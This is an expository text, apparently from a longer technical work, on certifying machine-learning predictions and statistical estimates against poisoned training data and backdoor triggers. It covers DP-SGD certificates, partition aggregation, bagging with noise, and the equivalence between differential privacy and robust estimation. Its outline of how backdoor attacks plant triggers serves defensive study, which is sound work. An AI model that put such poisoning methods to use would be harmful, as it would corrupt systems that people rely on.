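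A certified vote can still fail if the defender takes too few samples. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the top two classes almost equally likely. A finite number of samples may then not show clearly which class is ahead, in which case their procedure returns no prediction. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class stays well ahead of the second.

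### Estimating A and B

Nobody can calculate the exact class probabilities of a neural network under noise, so defenders estimate them by sampling. For smoothing, each sample is one pass of a noisy image through a trained network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that smoothing still usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input.

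Each sample used to certify a prediction against poisoned training data requires a complete training run. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each setting in their main certified-accuracy tests, which was feasible because the models were small and trained for only a few rounds. A round on the Twitter data took about six seconds, so 1,000 runs of three rounds would take about five hours on one machine. The runs can proceed in parallel, and the same models can be used for every test case, but this many runs would be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

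Sampling error also reduces the certified radius. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues accounted for it with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. With n models and an error probability of ψ, they subtracted √(ln(1/ψ)/(2n)) from the estimate of A and added it to the estimate of B. The table applies this correction to estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, at ψ = 1%, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

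| Models trained | Correction | Certified k, margin condition | Certified k, two-class bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.152 | 5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 8 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 10 | 14 |
| Exact probabilities | 0 | 10 | 16 |

The correction is the same size however strongly the models agree, so it is larger than necessary when they are unanimous. If all 1,000 models give the same answer, Hoeffding's inequality still allows B to be as high as 4.8%, and the margin condition certifies 14 records. Cohen and colleagues use a limit designed for counting votes. Here, that limit shows with the same 99% confidence that A is at least 99.5%, which raises the certified radius to 26 records without further training.

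Training many models also weakens the privacy of the people in the data, because the epsilons of the runs add up. For the aeroplane-and-bird task, Xie and colleagues give a compromise of 70 models at ε = 0.1451 each, which has a total ε of about 10.15 and certifies up to about four attackers at 80% confidence. Training more models does not reduce the number of attackers that the vote can withstand, because A and B describe the outcome of a single run and the margin condition therefore still uses 0.1451.

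## How many poisoned training examples a noisily trained model can withstand

The margin condition requires only the final ε and δ of a training procedure. Certificates that use the details of noisy training can cover several times as many poisoned examples, because each example is used in only a small fraction of the training steps. These certificates are also easier to get wrong. One published in 2023 underestimated the combined effect that several poisoned examples can have when they appear in the same batch.

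### A single training step

DP-SGD repeats the same step thousands of times. In each step, it draws a random batch by including each training example independently with probability q. For each example in the batch, it computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights most affects the error on that example. It shortens any gradient longer than the clipping length to that length, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the clipping length. It then uses the noisy total to update the weights.

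If an attacker plants k poisoned examples, the number that enter a batch follows a binomial distribution with mean kq. Clipping limits each example's gradient to one clipping length, but the poisoned gradients can all point the same way. So j poisoned examples in a batch can move the total by up to j clipping lengths, or j/σ standard deviations of the noise.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues) reports an experiment that trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with an average batch size of 128 and a noise level of σ = 3. Each image therefore has a probability q of 0.256% of being included in a given batch, so with 100 poisoned images, most batches contain none.

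| Poisoned images in the batch | Share of steps | Largest push, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 19.9% | 0.33 |
| 2 or more | 2.7% | 0.67 or more |

The poisoned images have very little effect in one step, but they can push in the same direction at every step, and eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps. Over T steps, their average total push is Tkq clipping lengths, while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is only σ√T clipping lengths. The ratio of push to noise is therefore kq√T/σ.

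Saxena and colleagues observe that, at noise levels like theirs, a step with random sampling behaves much like a step on every example with noise σ/q. Training as a whole is then approximately μ-Gaussian differentially private, with μ = q√T/σ, which is 0.048 here. Each poisoned image can shift the z-score of any outcome by about that much. If 90% of training runs give one label and 10% give another, the prediction stays the same with up to about 26 changed images.

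The same training has an ε of roughly 0.15 at a δ of one in 100,000. With these values, the margin condition certifies only seven changed images.

Under the same approximation, training for E passes over n examples with an average batch of b gives μ = √(Eb/n)/σ. Doubling the noise σ doubles the number of poisoned examples a given vote can withstand, although noisier models usually agree less. Going from 8 passes to 15 cuts the number by 27%. With four times as much data and the same batch size, the model withstands twice as many poisoned examples, but they make up half as large a share of the dataset.

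### The 2023 certificate and its error

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, applied this kind of analysis to individual predictions. They assume an attacker who knows the data, the training method and the voting rule, has unlimited computing power, and can add, delete or modify up to r examples. Liu and colleagues measure these changes by the symmetric difference between the original and poisoned datasets, in which a modified example counts twice.

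A new group privacy bound, stated in terms of Rényi divergence, applies to Gaussian noise with random sampling. Certificates based on this bound reportedly cover more than twice as many poisoned examples as those from earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

The bound treats the r changed examples as one example that enters batches more often. Its sampling rate is 1 − (1 − q)^r, the chance that at least one of them enters a batch. However, it wrongly leaves the sensitivity at one clipping length, even though the r examples can move the total by r clipping lengths if they all enter the same batch. Saxena and colleagues traced the mistake to a supporting theorem that assumes a sensitivity of at most 1 between datasets differing in r examples. Clipping guarantees that only for datasets differing in one example.

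Their corrected bound keeps the sampling rate and divides the noise by r:

sampling rate 1 − (1 − q)^r, noise σ/r.

The corrected bound is valid but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch that contains at least one changed example as if it contained all of them. With 100 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 setting, 22.6% of batches contain at least one, and 88% of those contain exactly one.

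The size of the correction is easiest to see in a two-class vote that splits 90% to 10%, with the CIFAR-10 training settings above.

| Analysis | Changed images certified |
|---|---|
| 2023 bound, as published | 20 |
| 2023 bound, corrected | 3 |
| Counting the changed images in each batch | about 26 |

The published formula's answer of 20 happens to be safe here, because a more exact analysis supports 26. The formula assumes that changed images can push a batch's total by at most one clipping length, which is nearly right when batches rarely contain more than one changed image. The assumption fails when batches contain many. With 2,000 changed images in the training set, an average batch contains about five, which can push the total by five clipping lengths, so a certificate based on the formula could be false.

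The proof behind the 2023 claim of a doubling is therefore invalid, and the corrected bound would certify far fewer examples. Liu and colleagues' idea of analysing the sampling directly was still good, as the last row of the table shows.

### Counting the poisoned examples in each batch

Saxena and colleagues avoid both the error and the pessimism by keeping track of how many changed examples enter each batch. They also treat additions and removals separately. Suppose the attacker removes r₋ examples and adds r₊. In a step on the original data, i of the removed examples enter the batch and push the total i clipping lengths one way. In a step on the changed data, j of the added examples enter and push it j lengths the other way. The worst case for one step is then a comparison between two one-dimensional distributions:

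P = Σᵢ P[i of r₋ enter] · N(i, σ²), Q = Σⱼ P[j of r₊ enter] · N(−j, σ²),

where N(m, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. No real pair of original and changed datasets is easier to tell apart in one step than P and Q.

A program then combines the steps. At each possible output, the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of P and Q measures how much more likely that output is with one dataset than with the other. These log-ratios add up from step to step, so the program can find the distribution of their total by repeated convolution, the standard operation for adding independent random quantities. Saxena and colleagues used Google's differential privacy library to do this and obtain a privacy profile δ(ε) for the whole training run.

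The profile gives a certificate directly. If the leading class has probability A and the runner-up has B, the prediction stays the same when

max over ε of e^(−ε)(A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest probability the attacker can give the leader. The second is one minus the highest probability the attacker can give the runner-up. Each term can use whichever ε, positive or negative, gives the strongest limit, so the defender doesn't have to choose a single pair (ε, δ).

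To certify R changes, the program checks every split between additions and removals, from R additions to R removals, in R + 1 calculations. Merging the splits into one profile by taking the highest δ at each ε would be simpler, but the worst split may differ from one ε to another, in which case the merged profile matches no attack that anyone could carry out.

Saxena and colleagues illustrate this gain with 100 changes and σ = 0.05, but their training experiments use σ = 3, which is sixty times as much noise. At σ = 3 the gain is probably small, because the Gaussian approximation depends only on the total number of changes.

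For DP-SGD with additions and removals of training examples, the certificate is provably the best possible for a method that uses only the training settings and the class probabilities. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the data or the model.

### The models they trained

Saxena and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, that had been trained on ImageNet without noise. They then trained it with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 or MNIST for eight passes in the main tests, with 50 randomly altered versions of each image and a clipping length of 1. Starting from a trained model makes it easier to learn despite heavy noise, but it also means the certificates do not cover poisoned images in ImageNet.

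ResNet-18 ordinarily normalises its internal values using averages over the current batch. Clipping a poisoned image's gradient would not be enough to limit its effect, because the image could also influence the gradients of the other images in its batch. Saxena and colleagues therefore froze the averages at their values from the earlier training. In their tests, this gave much better accuracy than replacing the normalisation layers with group normalisation, the usual solution in private training.

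The new analysis certified more predictions with these models than Rényi accounting did. Its certificates, like others of this type, apply to a vote over many training runs, and Saxena and colleagues list the computation required for those runs as a limitation.

### When the attacker also alters the test image

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples containing a trigger, then adds the trigger to an image they want the model to misclassify. A certificate for training data alone covers only the test image the defender checked. Because the defender does not know the trigger in advance, they would need to check every possible version of the image.

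Saxena and colleagues cover all triggers up to a chosen size by adding Gaussian noise to the test image as well. The log-ratios from the test noise add to those from training, so the program handles the two together as if classification were one more step. Under the Gaussian approximation, the combined shift in z-score is

√((kμ)² + (r/s)²),

where r is the Euclidean length of the change to the image and s is the standard deviation of the test noise. If r equals s, the 90% to 10% vote on CIFAR-10 survives about 16 changed training images instead of 26.

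They also consider an attacker who can alter up to K training images, each by a limited amount, and a defender who adds noise to the images themselves. Their theorem multiplies the privacy profile by the probability that the noise fails to hide the alteration, which is 38% when the alteration's length equals the noise's standard deviation.

That factor is correct for a single altered image but seems too small for several. If K images all move by the same length, their combined displacement is √K times as long. With enough images, the change would be obvious from their average, but the printed bound would still limit the change in any probability to 38 points. The certificates therefore appear to overstate robustness against this kind of attacker.

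### Splitting the data instead of adding noise

Levine and Feizi's *deep partition aggregation* (2021) protects a vote without adding noise during training. It divides the training data into N separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and returns the most common answer. A changed example can affect only the models whose parts contain it.

Saxena and colleagues describe this in terms of differential privacy by imagining a procedure that picks one of the N parts at random and trains on it. Suppose R changes affect at most R parts. The procedure then picks an unaffected part with probability at least 1 − R/N and behaves exactly as before. Otherwise, its output may change in any way. The probability of any outcome can therefore change by at most R/N, which is a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = R/N.

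This guarantee gives almost no privacy, but it is enough for a certificate, because R changes can lower the leader's share of the vote by at most R/N and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The leader stays ahead if

A − B > 2R/N.

With 100 models and a vote of 80 to 15, for example, the prediction stays the same after 32 changes, since each affected model can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up.

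Rose and Oprea point out that when the rule assigns examples to parts by hashing their contents, replacing an example can affect both the part that loses the original and the part that receives the replacement. For replacements, δ rises to 2R/N and the certified number roughly halves.

Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with partitions of 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and of 100, 150 and 200 parts on MNIST. In a two-class vote with the CIFAR-10 settings, the two formulas give the following certified radii for additions and removals.

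| Leader's share of the vote | 100 separate parts | DP-SGD, σ = 3, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19 | about 10 |
| 90% | 39 | about 26 |
| 99% | 48 | about 47 |
| All models agree | 49 | about 52, after 1,000 runs |

At equal vote shares, splitting the data into 100 parts certifies more changes than DP-SGD up to a limit of just under 50, because 50 changes could always flip half the votes. DP-SGD has no such limit and could certify more than 60 changes if 10,000 runs all agreed. Splitting the data into 150 parts raises the limit to 74 changes, and 200 parts raises it to 99.

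The vote shares will usually differ, however. Each of the 100 CIFAR-10 models learns from only 500 images, while every DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000, with noise. Small parts of the training data may be enough to train accurate models on an easy task, such as recognising handwritten digits. On a harder task, models trained on small parts are likely to be more divided in their votes, which favours DP-SGD.

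Splitting the data also greatly reduces the computation needed for certification. The 100 models give the exact probabilities A and B, and the defender can reuse the models for every test image. DP-SGD needs a thousand or more training runs to estimate A and B well.

The two kinds of noise can work together. If the defender divides the data and also adds noise to the test image, with privacy profile δ_b(ε), the combined profile is

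δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

The procedure picks an affected part with probability R/N, which gives the attacker full control. Otherwise, only the test noise limits the attacker. In a two-class vote of 90% to 10%, altering 10 of the 100 parts reduces the largest certified change to the test image from 1.28 to 1.08 standard deviations of the test noise.

### When attackers can only alter existing examples slightly

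The certificates from DP-SGD and from splitting the data hold whatever a poisoned example contains. Some attackers have less freedom, such as someone who must keep alterations to photographs faint so that they pass a human check. Rose and Oprea give certificates that take advantage of such limits.

The attacker can replace up to m training examples, change each image by at most a given length, and, in some versions, change its label or the test image too. The defender trains thousands of models, each on a random sample of examples drawn with replacement, after adding noise to the images and sometimes to the labels. Because the noise is in the data rather than in the training procedure, the certificate holds for any training algorithm.

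Without noise on the images, this defence closely resembles splitting the data. A bag of size b drawn from n examples contains at least one of the m altered examples with probability 1 − (1 − m/n)^b. As with splitting, this gives a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ equal to that probability. If b is n/100 and m is 10, δ is about 9.5%, compared with 10% when the data is split into 100 separate parts.

Noise on the images makes it possible to certify more, because a bag with an altered image no longer gives the attacker full control. Rose and Oprea bound the effect using *f-divergences*, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions that includes total variation distance. They first calculate the divergence for a bag with s altered images, and then average over s. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and alterations of length at most d, the s altered images have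 a combined displacement of at most d√s. The total variation distance for the whole procedure is therefore at most

Σₛ P[s altered images in the bag] · (2Φ(d√s/(2σ)) − 1).

The table applies this formula to one of the paper's MNIST settings, with bags of 100 images and σ = 0.5, when the attacker has altered 1% of the training data.

| Longest alteration to an image | Largest change in any probability | Lead the winning class needs |
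|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8 points | 57.6 points |
| 1 | 48.2 points | 96.3 points |
| 2 | 61.6 points | no lead is enough |
| Unlimited | 63.4 points | no lead is enough |

Rose and Oprea's full method also uses other divergences and can certify somewhat more than total variation alone, but the table still shows why the advantage of limiting the attacker disappears quickly. At a length of 2, the noise hides so little of each alteration that the limit barely helps, and their measured certificates for MNIST almost match those for unlimited alterations.

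Rose and Oprea compared their defence against backdoor attacks with RAB, an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without drawing bags. The task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker could change each poisoned training image and the test image by a length of up to 1 but could not change labels. RAB certified nothing useful once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Their method still had a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned, or about 260 of the 13,007 images.

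The difference comes from the bags. RAB keeps every poisoned image, so its noise has to grow with the square root of their number. A bag of 100 images contains only about two of the 260 poisoned ones, so much less noise can hide them.

Adding noise to labels was less successful, improving on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. There it helped extend certificates to as much as 3.5% of the training data for telling ones from sevens. Rose and Oprea explain that an image can lose some detail and remain recognisable, whereas the label is the model's only indication of what to learn. When nothing was poisoned, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noisy images.

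The type of noise mattered less than its amount. Gaussian noise gave the best certificates in most of the MNIST tests. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes and the share of poisoned images was moderate. Laplace noise did slightly better than Gaussian under the same limit, but only when at least 1.5% of the images were poisoned.

The certificates do not cover attackers who insert or delete examples. They suit a fixed collection whose entries someone might tamper with, such as a stored set of medical scans, but not a training set built from whatever a website's users upload. DP-SGD and splitting by hash cover insertions and deletions, and neither requires the defender to guess how small the attacker's alterations will be.

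## When a private estimate stays accurate on corrupted data

A certificate for a prediction shows that the most likely label stays the same. Many uses of data need a number instead, such as the typical depth of flood water in a county's homes. False records will usually move such a number a little, so a useful guarantee limits how far it can be from the truth.

Statisticians have studied this problem, called *robust estimation*, since the 1960s. Suppose the council draws a random sample of n households, and an adversary who has read the whole sample alters up to a fraction τ of the records. An estimator is robust at τ, with error α and failure probability β, if its answer is within α of the county's true value with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the adversary does. The average is not robust. In a sample of 1,000, one household that claims 10 kilometres of water raises the average by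 10 metres, while the median hardly changes.

Dwork and Lei first connected robust statistics to differential privacy in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). They argued that robust estimators are an excellent starting point for private ones, since both must be insensitive to a few records. The converse, that private estimators are robust, follows directly from the k-epsilon ceiling.

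### Rare failures stay fairly rare

Suppose an ε-differentially private estimator is wrong by more than α with probability β on honest data. The answers that far from the truth form a set of outputs, so the ceiling applies to them. After k changed records,

failure probability ≤ e^(kε) · β.

If k is at most ln(1/β)/(2ε), then e^(kε) is at most 1/√β, and the failure probability is at most √β.

For example, if β = 0.000001 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows k = 69 changes, and the limit is e^6.9 × 0.000001, or about 0.001. Every 23 further changes multiply the limit by about ten. At 139 changes it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

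Here β accounts for randomness in both the sample and the mechanism's noise. The ceiling holds for every sample, so it also holds on average. As before, the adversary may read the records but must not see the noise. Asi and colleagues give a version of this proof and call the result folklore.

The council's flood count comes close to this limit. With Laplace noise of scale 10, the published figure differs from the honest count by more than 138 about once in a million times. If 69 false reports raise the count, this happens about once in 2,000 times, which is half of what the limit allows because the false reports make only overestimates more likely.

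However, an error of 138 is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. If the council can tolerate an error of only 30, the failure probability on honest data is 5%, and the guarantee gives no protection once 30 reports are false. The same estimator therefore withstands more corruption when its users accept larger errors.

### Tolerating a fixed share of bad records

Research on robust estimation usually assumes that the adversary controls a constant fraction of the data, such as 1%, however large the sample is. The number of altered records is then τn, and to keep the final failure probability below 0.1% the estimator needs

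β ≤ 0.001 · e^(−τnε).

The table shows this requirement for τ = 1% and ε = 0.1.

| Sample size | Altered records | Highest failure probability allowed on honest data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 in 100 million |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 4 × 10^(−47) |

The failure probability on honest data has to shrink exponentially in nε. A simple count with Laplace noise meets this requirement. The chance that the noise shifts the estimated share of flooded homes by more than α is e^(−αnε), so the estimate withstands nearly any fraction of false records below α. Failure here means missing the share in the honest sample, but Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, prove the result for any set of acceptable outputs, so it also applies when failure means missing the county's true share.

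The paper also examines when other private estimators have such small failure probabilities. The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it many times and take the median answer. Running it t times raises ln(1/β), where β is the failure probability, roughly in proportion to t, but it also raises the total privacy loss from ε to tε. The number of false records the theorem covers depends on the ratio of these two quantities, so it barely changes.

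The important factor is how the required sample size depends on β. Georgiev and Hopkins study how to estimate a long list of averages when only s of them are nonzero. Ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, one of their algorithms needs a sample of order (s² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε), and a faster one needs s² · ln(1/β)/(α²ε).

Setting ln(1/β) to s² only doubles the sample the slower algorithm needs. The fraction of false records an algorithm withstands is of order ln(1/β)/(nε), so the slower algorithm then withstands a fraction of about α²/2. The faster algorithm needs a proportionally larger sample for any reduction in β, so its fraction stays near α²/s², which is 200 times smaller than the slower algorithm's when s = 20.

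Georgiev and Hopkins compare five private algorithms for this task. The theorem implies that three of them are robust to a substantial share of false records, but it doesn't guarantee this for the two fastest. Theoretically optimal private estimators often have the tiny failure probabilities the theorem requires, but someone who chooses an algorithm for its speed may not get this protection.

The argument also works only if δ is zero or extremely small. In the example with β = 0.000001, ε = 0.1 and 69 changed records, a δ of one in 100,000 raises the limit on the probability of failure from 0.1% to 9.5%. If a constant fraction of the records is false, δ must be exponentially small too, but designers usually make it only somewhat smaller than 1/n.

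*Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data in which each person contributes a batch of records, and counts corrupted people instead of corrupted records. If the failure probability is of order e^(−s), the estimate stays accurate even when a fraction of order s/(nε) of the batches is corrupted.

### What robustness makes expensive

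If a private estimator with a tiny failure probability is automatically robust, it needs at least as much data as the best robust estimator. Georgiev and Hopkins use this to prove limits on private statistics. One limit is for testing whether d normally distributed measurements are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Without privacy, a test on honest data needs a sample of order d, but a test that withstands a constant fraction of false records needs order d². A private test therefore also needs order d², unless its failure probability is too large for the theorem to guarantee robustness.

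Similar limits apply to computing time. For some tasks, researchers know of robust estimators that need little data but take exponential time, and have evidence that no fast algorithm can match them. A fast private estimator with a small enough failure probability would also be robust, so the same evidence suggests that it can't match them either.

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) concludes that fast algorithms for private regression cannot fully separate the effects of the number of variables and the logarithms of 1/δ and 1/β on the required sample size. With unlimited computing time, these quantities contribute separate, additive terms to the sample size.

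### A robust estimate that is not private

Suppose 1,011 households each measure the depth of water in their home to the nearest centimetre. Eleven measure 60 cm, and ten measure each of the other depths from 10 cm to 110 cm. The median is 60 cm. An adversary must alter 6 records to raise the median to 61 cm and 96 to raise it to 70 cm, so altering a tenth of the data moves the median by at most 10 cm.

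If the council published this median without noise, it would be robust but not private. Altering a sixth record can raise the probability of publishing 61 from zero to one, which no finite ε allows. This is compatible with robustness, which requires only that the values stay close, as 60 and 61 are. Differential privacy requires the probability of every set of outputs to stay similar when one record changes, however close the values are.

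A robust estimator has to work on most random samples from a well-behaved population, while a private one has to protect every possible dataset. In an earlier version of their paper, Dwork and Lei (2008) point out that even the median becomes sensitive when the population has almost nobody near the middle.

For example, if 505 homes are dry and 506 have 200 cm of water, the median is 200 cm, but altering one record can lower it to zero. If depths can range from 0 to 200 cm, the median's sensitivity is 200 cm, so Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 needs a scale of 20 metres. The council would have to add this much noise even to the evenly spread data, where altering one record cannot move the median.

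Differential privacy is a stricter requirement than robustness in both respects, but it usually covers fewer changed records. Its bound on output probabilities is useful for up to about 1/ε changed records, or ten at ε = 0.1, regardless of the sample size. A robust estimator may tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the records, which could be 100,000 in a sample of a million.

### Using robustness to get privacy

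Dwork and Lei's solution, *Propose-Test-Release*, tests the data first. It proposes a limit on how much one record can change the statistic, checks privately whether this limit is safe for the data, and publishes a noisy answer only if it is.

To estimate the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the data, the procedure divides the possible values into bins. With 10,000 records, each bin's upper end is about 11% above its lower end. The procedure counts how many records would have to change to move the interquartile range into another bin, and adds noise to this count. If the noisy count is above about 86, it publishes the interquartile range multiplied by a random factor. Otherwise it tries again with the bins shifted by half a width, in case the first attempt failed only because the interquartile range was near the edge of a bin. If the second attempt also fails,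 it gives no answer.

The procedure almost always answers on well-behaved data and almost always refuses on data where a few records could change the result. It needs a positive δ because there is a small chance that it answers when it should refuse. Asi and colleagues point out that its error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε.

Their own method turns the number of records that would have to change into a score for every possible answer. For a dataset D and an answer t, let len(D, t) be the smallest number of records that one would have to change for the robust estimator to return t. The *inverse-sensitivity mechanism* draws its answer at random, with

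P[t] proportional to e^(−ε · len(D, t)/2).

This is a case of McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism. Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability is a weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The table shows how the mechanism works on the 1,011 flood depths at ε = 0.1.

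| Published median | Records one would have to change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0 | 21.0% |
| 61 cm | 6 | 15.5% |
| 65 cm | 46 | 2.1% |
| 70 cm | 96 | 0.17% |
| 80 cm | 196 | 0.0012% |

The published figure is within 5 cm of the true sample median about 93.5% of the time. At the same ε, Laplace noise would have a scale of 20 metres. If half the homes are dry and half have 200 cm of water, changing at most one home's reading can make any depth from 0 to 200 cm the median, so the mechanism picks a depth almost uniformly at random. The output is useless in this case, although the privacy guarantee still holds.

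### How much robustness the conversion needs

The mechanism is accurate if every answer that takes few changes is close to the truth, which is what robustness guarantees. Asi and colleagues consider an estimate of d numbers whose overall size is at most R. They prove that the private version has at most four times the robust estimator's error α, with a failure probability of at most 2β, if the robust estimator withstands

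k = 2(d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))/ε

changed records. Here α₀ is a precision that the designer chooses, no larger than α. With one number, R/α₀ = 100, β = 1% and ε = 0.1, k is about 184, whether the sample has a thousand records or a million. With 100 numbers it is about 9,300. There are far more wrong answers in many dimensions, so the mechanism has to give each of them a much lower weight.

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same conversion in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. Their analysis uses the estimator's error at every level of corruption instead of just one. For the average of d measurements with a bell-shaped distribution, it gives a private estimator whose required sample size is within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

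The conversion is not always this efficient. When the goal is to keep the error small in every coordinate, the standard analysis gives a sample size with a term proportional to d. Hopkins and colleagues show that this term need only grow as d^(2/3), leaving out its dependence on ε and the required accuracy. The standard analysis ignores the fact that an adversary who pushes one coordinate as far as possible cannot push all the others equally far.

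For pure differential privacy, both papers need the answer to lie within a known range. An adversary who controls more than half of the records can move the median anywhere, so without that limit, infinitely many answers would have the same weight and the probabilities could not add up to 1. A positive δ solves this problem because the mechanism can then exclude answers that take too many changes to reach. Hopkins and colleagues' version also gives no answer when the data is too fragile. It requires the original estimator to be stable on every dataset it accepts, not just on typical ones.

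The main practical obstacle is computation. Finding the score for a median takes only counting, but for a complicated estimator the mechanism may have to consider each possible answer and search through all the ways of altering the data. Asi and colleagues' conversion preserves accuracy but not speed, and they leave open whether a general fast conversion exists.

Hopkins and colleagues give polynomial-time versions for some important cases using the *Sum-of-Squares* method, which replaces a hard search with an optimisation problem that computers can solve. To learn a bell-shaped distribution over d measurements, their algorithm needs a sample whose size grows roughly as d². For earlier fast algorithms that were both private and robust, it grew as d^3.5.

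*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses one direction of the link to build private estimators and the other to prove limits on fast ones. According to the paper, Hopkins and colleagues' conversion also works when the target is a statistic of the sample itself, not only when it is a fixed property of the population.

### How close the equivalence is

When estimating a single number, the two conversions nearly reverse each other. With ε = 0.1, R/α₀ = 100 and 184 altered records, a private estimator that fails once in ten billion times on honest data fails at most 1% of the time on the altered data, with the same error limit. In the other direction, with the same values, a robust estimator that fails 1% of the time after 184 alterations can be converted into a private estimator that has at most four times the error and fails at most 2% of the time on honest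 data.

Asi and colleagues show that the lowest possible error of a private estimator equals that of a robust one, up to a constant factor, when τ is of order ln(n)/(nε). The logarithm appears because they let the failure probabilities shrink as powers of n. For an estimate of d numbers, the two errors may differ by a further factor of roughly d.

The February 2023 version of the proof has a gap. The robust estimator's failure probability is chosen from a range that extends above 1, so the proof doesn't guarantee that this probability is small. The two conversions still support the version of the result in the example, which compares the robust estimator with private ones at two different failure probabilities.

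Constant factors can matter a great deal here, as Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* for the problem of deciding which of two known populations a sample came from. Suppose a survey question has three answers. In one town, nobody gives the first answer and the other two are equally common. In another, the shares are 0.2%, 50.9% and 48.9%.

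With honest data, a sample of roughly 1,000 is enough, because a single instance of the first answer proves that the sample came from the second town. An adversary who can alter somewhat more than 0.2% of the records can erase every such answer. The test must then rely on a difference of about one percentage point in the other answers, so this small increase in corruption raises the required sample tenfold, to roughly 10,000.

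The sample size required for privacy has no such jumps, since halving ε at most roughly doubles it. Private and robust tests can differ in this way despite being equivalent up to constant factors for this problem because, as Vallinayagam and colleagues point out, the conversions between them link τ to 1/(nε), not to ε alone.

In the example, as the sample grows from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the smallest ε at which a private test works falls in proportion to 1/n, so nε stays constant. The tolerated fraction of corrupted data also stays constant, at about 0.1%. Near 10,000 records, this minimum ε can fall by another factor of ten with almost no extra data, and the tolerated fraction then rises to about 1%.

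A defender can't assume that slightly more data will make a test slightly more robust. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that no general procedure can take an arbitrary robust test and make it withstand 1.01 times as much corruption as before by increasing the sample by only a constant factor.

### Staying near the truth and staying put

An estimate can stay near the truth while a manipulator moves it noticeably. If the answers with honest and with altered data are both within α of the true value, they may be up to 2α apart. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) study this movement in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. They define *empirical sensitivity* as the furthest an adversary can move the answer from what the honest sample would have given.

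For the median of n values from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the ordinary sampling error is of order 1/√n, or about 0.01 for 10,000 records. The usual definition of robustness therefore allows one altered record to move the median by about that much. Iverson and colleagues show that the altered record moves the median by order 1/n, which is a hundred times smaller for 10,000 records.

They also prove that an accurate estimator can't stay completely still. For the average of d such measurements, an adversary who alters a fraction τ of the records can move any estimator with near-optimal accuracy by at least a constant times

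τ + √(τd/n).

With 100 measurements, 10,000 records and τ = 1%, this is about 0.02, ignoring the constant, compared with an ordinary error of about 0.1. The second term appears even when someone replaces randomly chosen records with new, genuine ones from the same population, because an estimator that learns from its sample has to respond when the sample changes.

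## When the guarantee does not cover the manipulator

An estimator that withstands 69 altered records may give no protection against someone who controls 700. The k-epsilon ceiling also fails if staff use the raw data outside the private procedure, or if the manipulator's own device is supposed to add the noise. In such cases the proof is still correct, but one of its premises is false.

### One person with many records

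Suppose residents log the water level at their homes in an app, and the council counts the readings above a danger mark. The council adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the count, so ε is 0.1 per reading. For a resident who has logged 300 readings, ε is 300 × 0.1 = 30, so the guarantee allows that resident to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^30, which is more than ten trillion.

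The council's guarantee is *record-level*, because it treats each reading as one record. The council can turn it into a user-level guarantee, which covers everything one user sends, by capping the number of readings it counts from each account. With a cap of m readings, one account can change the count by at most m, and noise of scale 10 gives a user-level ε of m/10. A cap of five gives 0.5. To reach 0.1, the council can count only one reading per account, or keep the cap at five and raise the noise scale to 50. The first option discards most of the readings from its most active observers, and the second makes the count less accurate.

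Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, argue that record-level noise is often too weak even to protect privacy, its original purpose. Records from a specialised hospital, for example, tend to resemble one another, and noise calibrated to one record can't hide a pattern they all share. Xiang and colleagues also prove a minimum error for user-level private learning that does not shrink when users hold more records, because in the worst case all of a user's records are identical.

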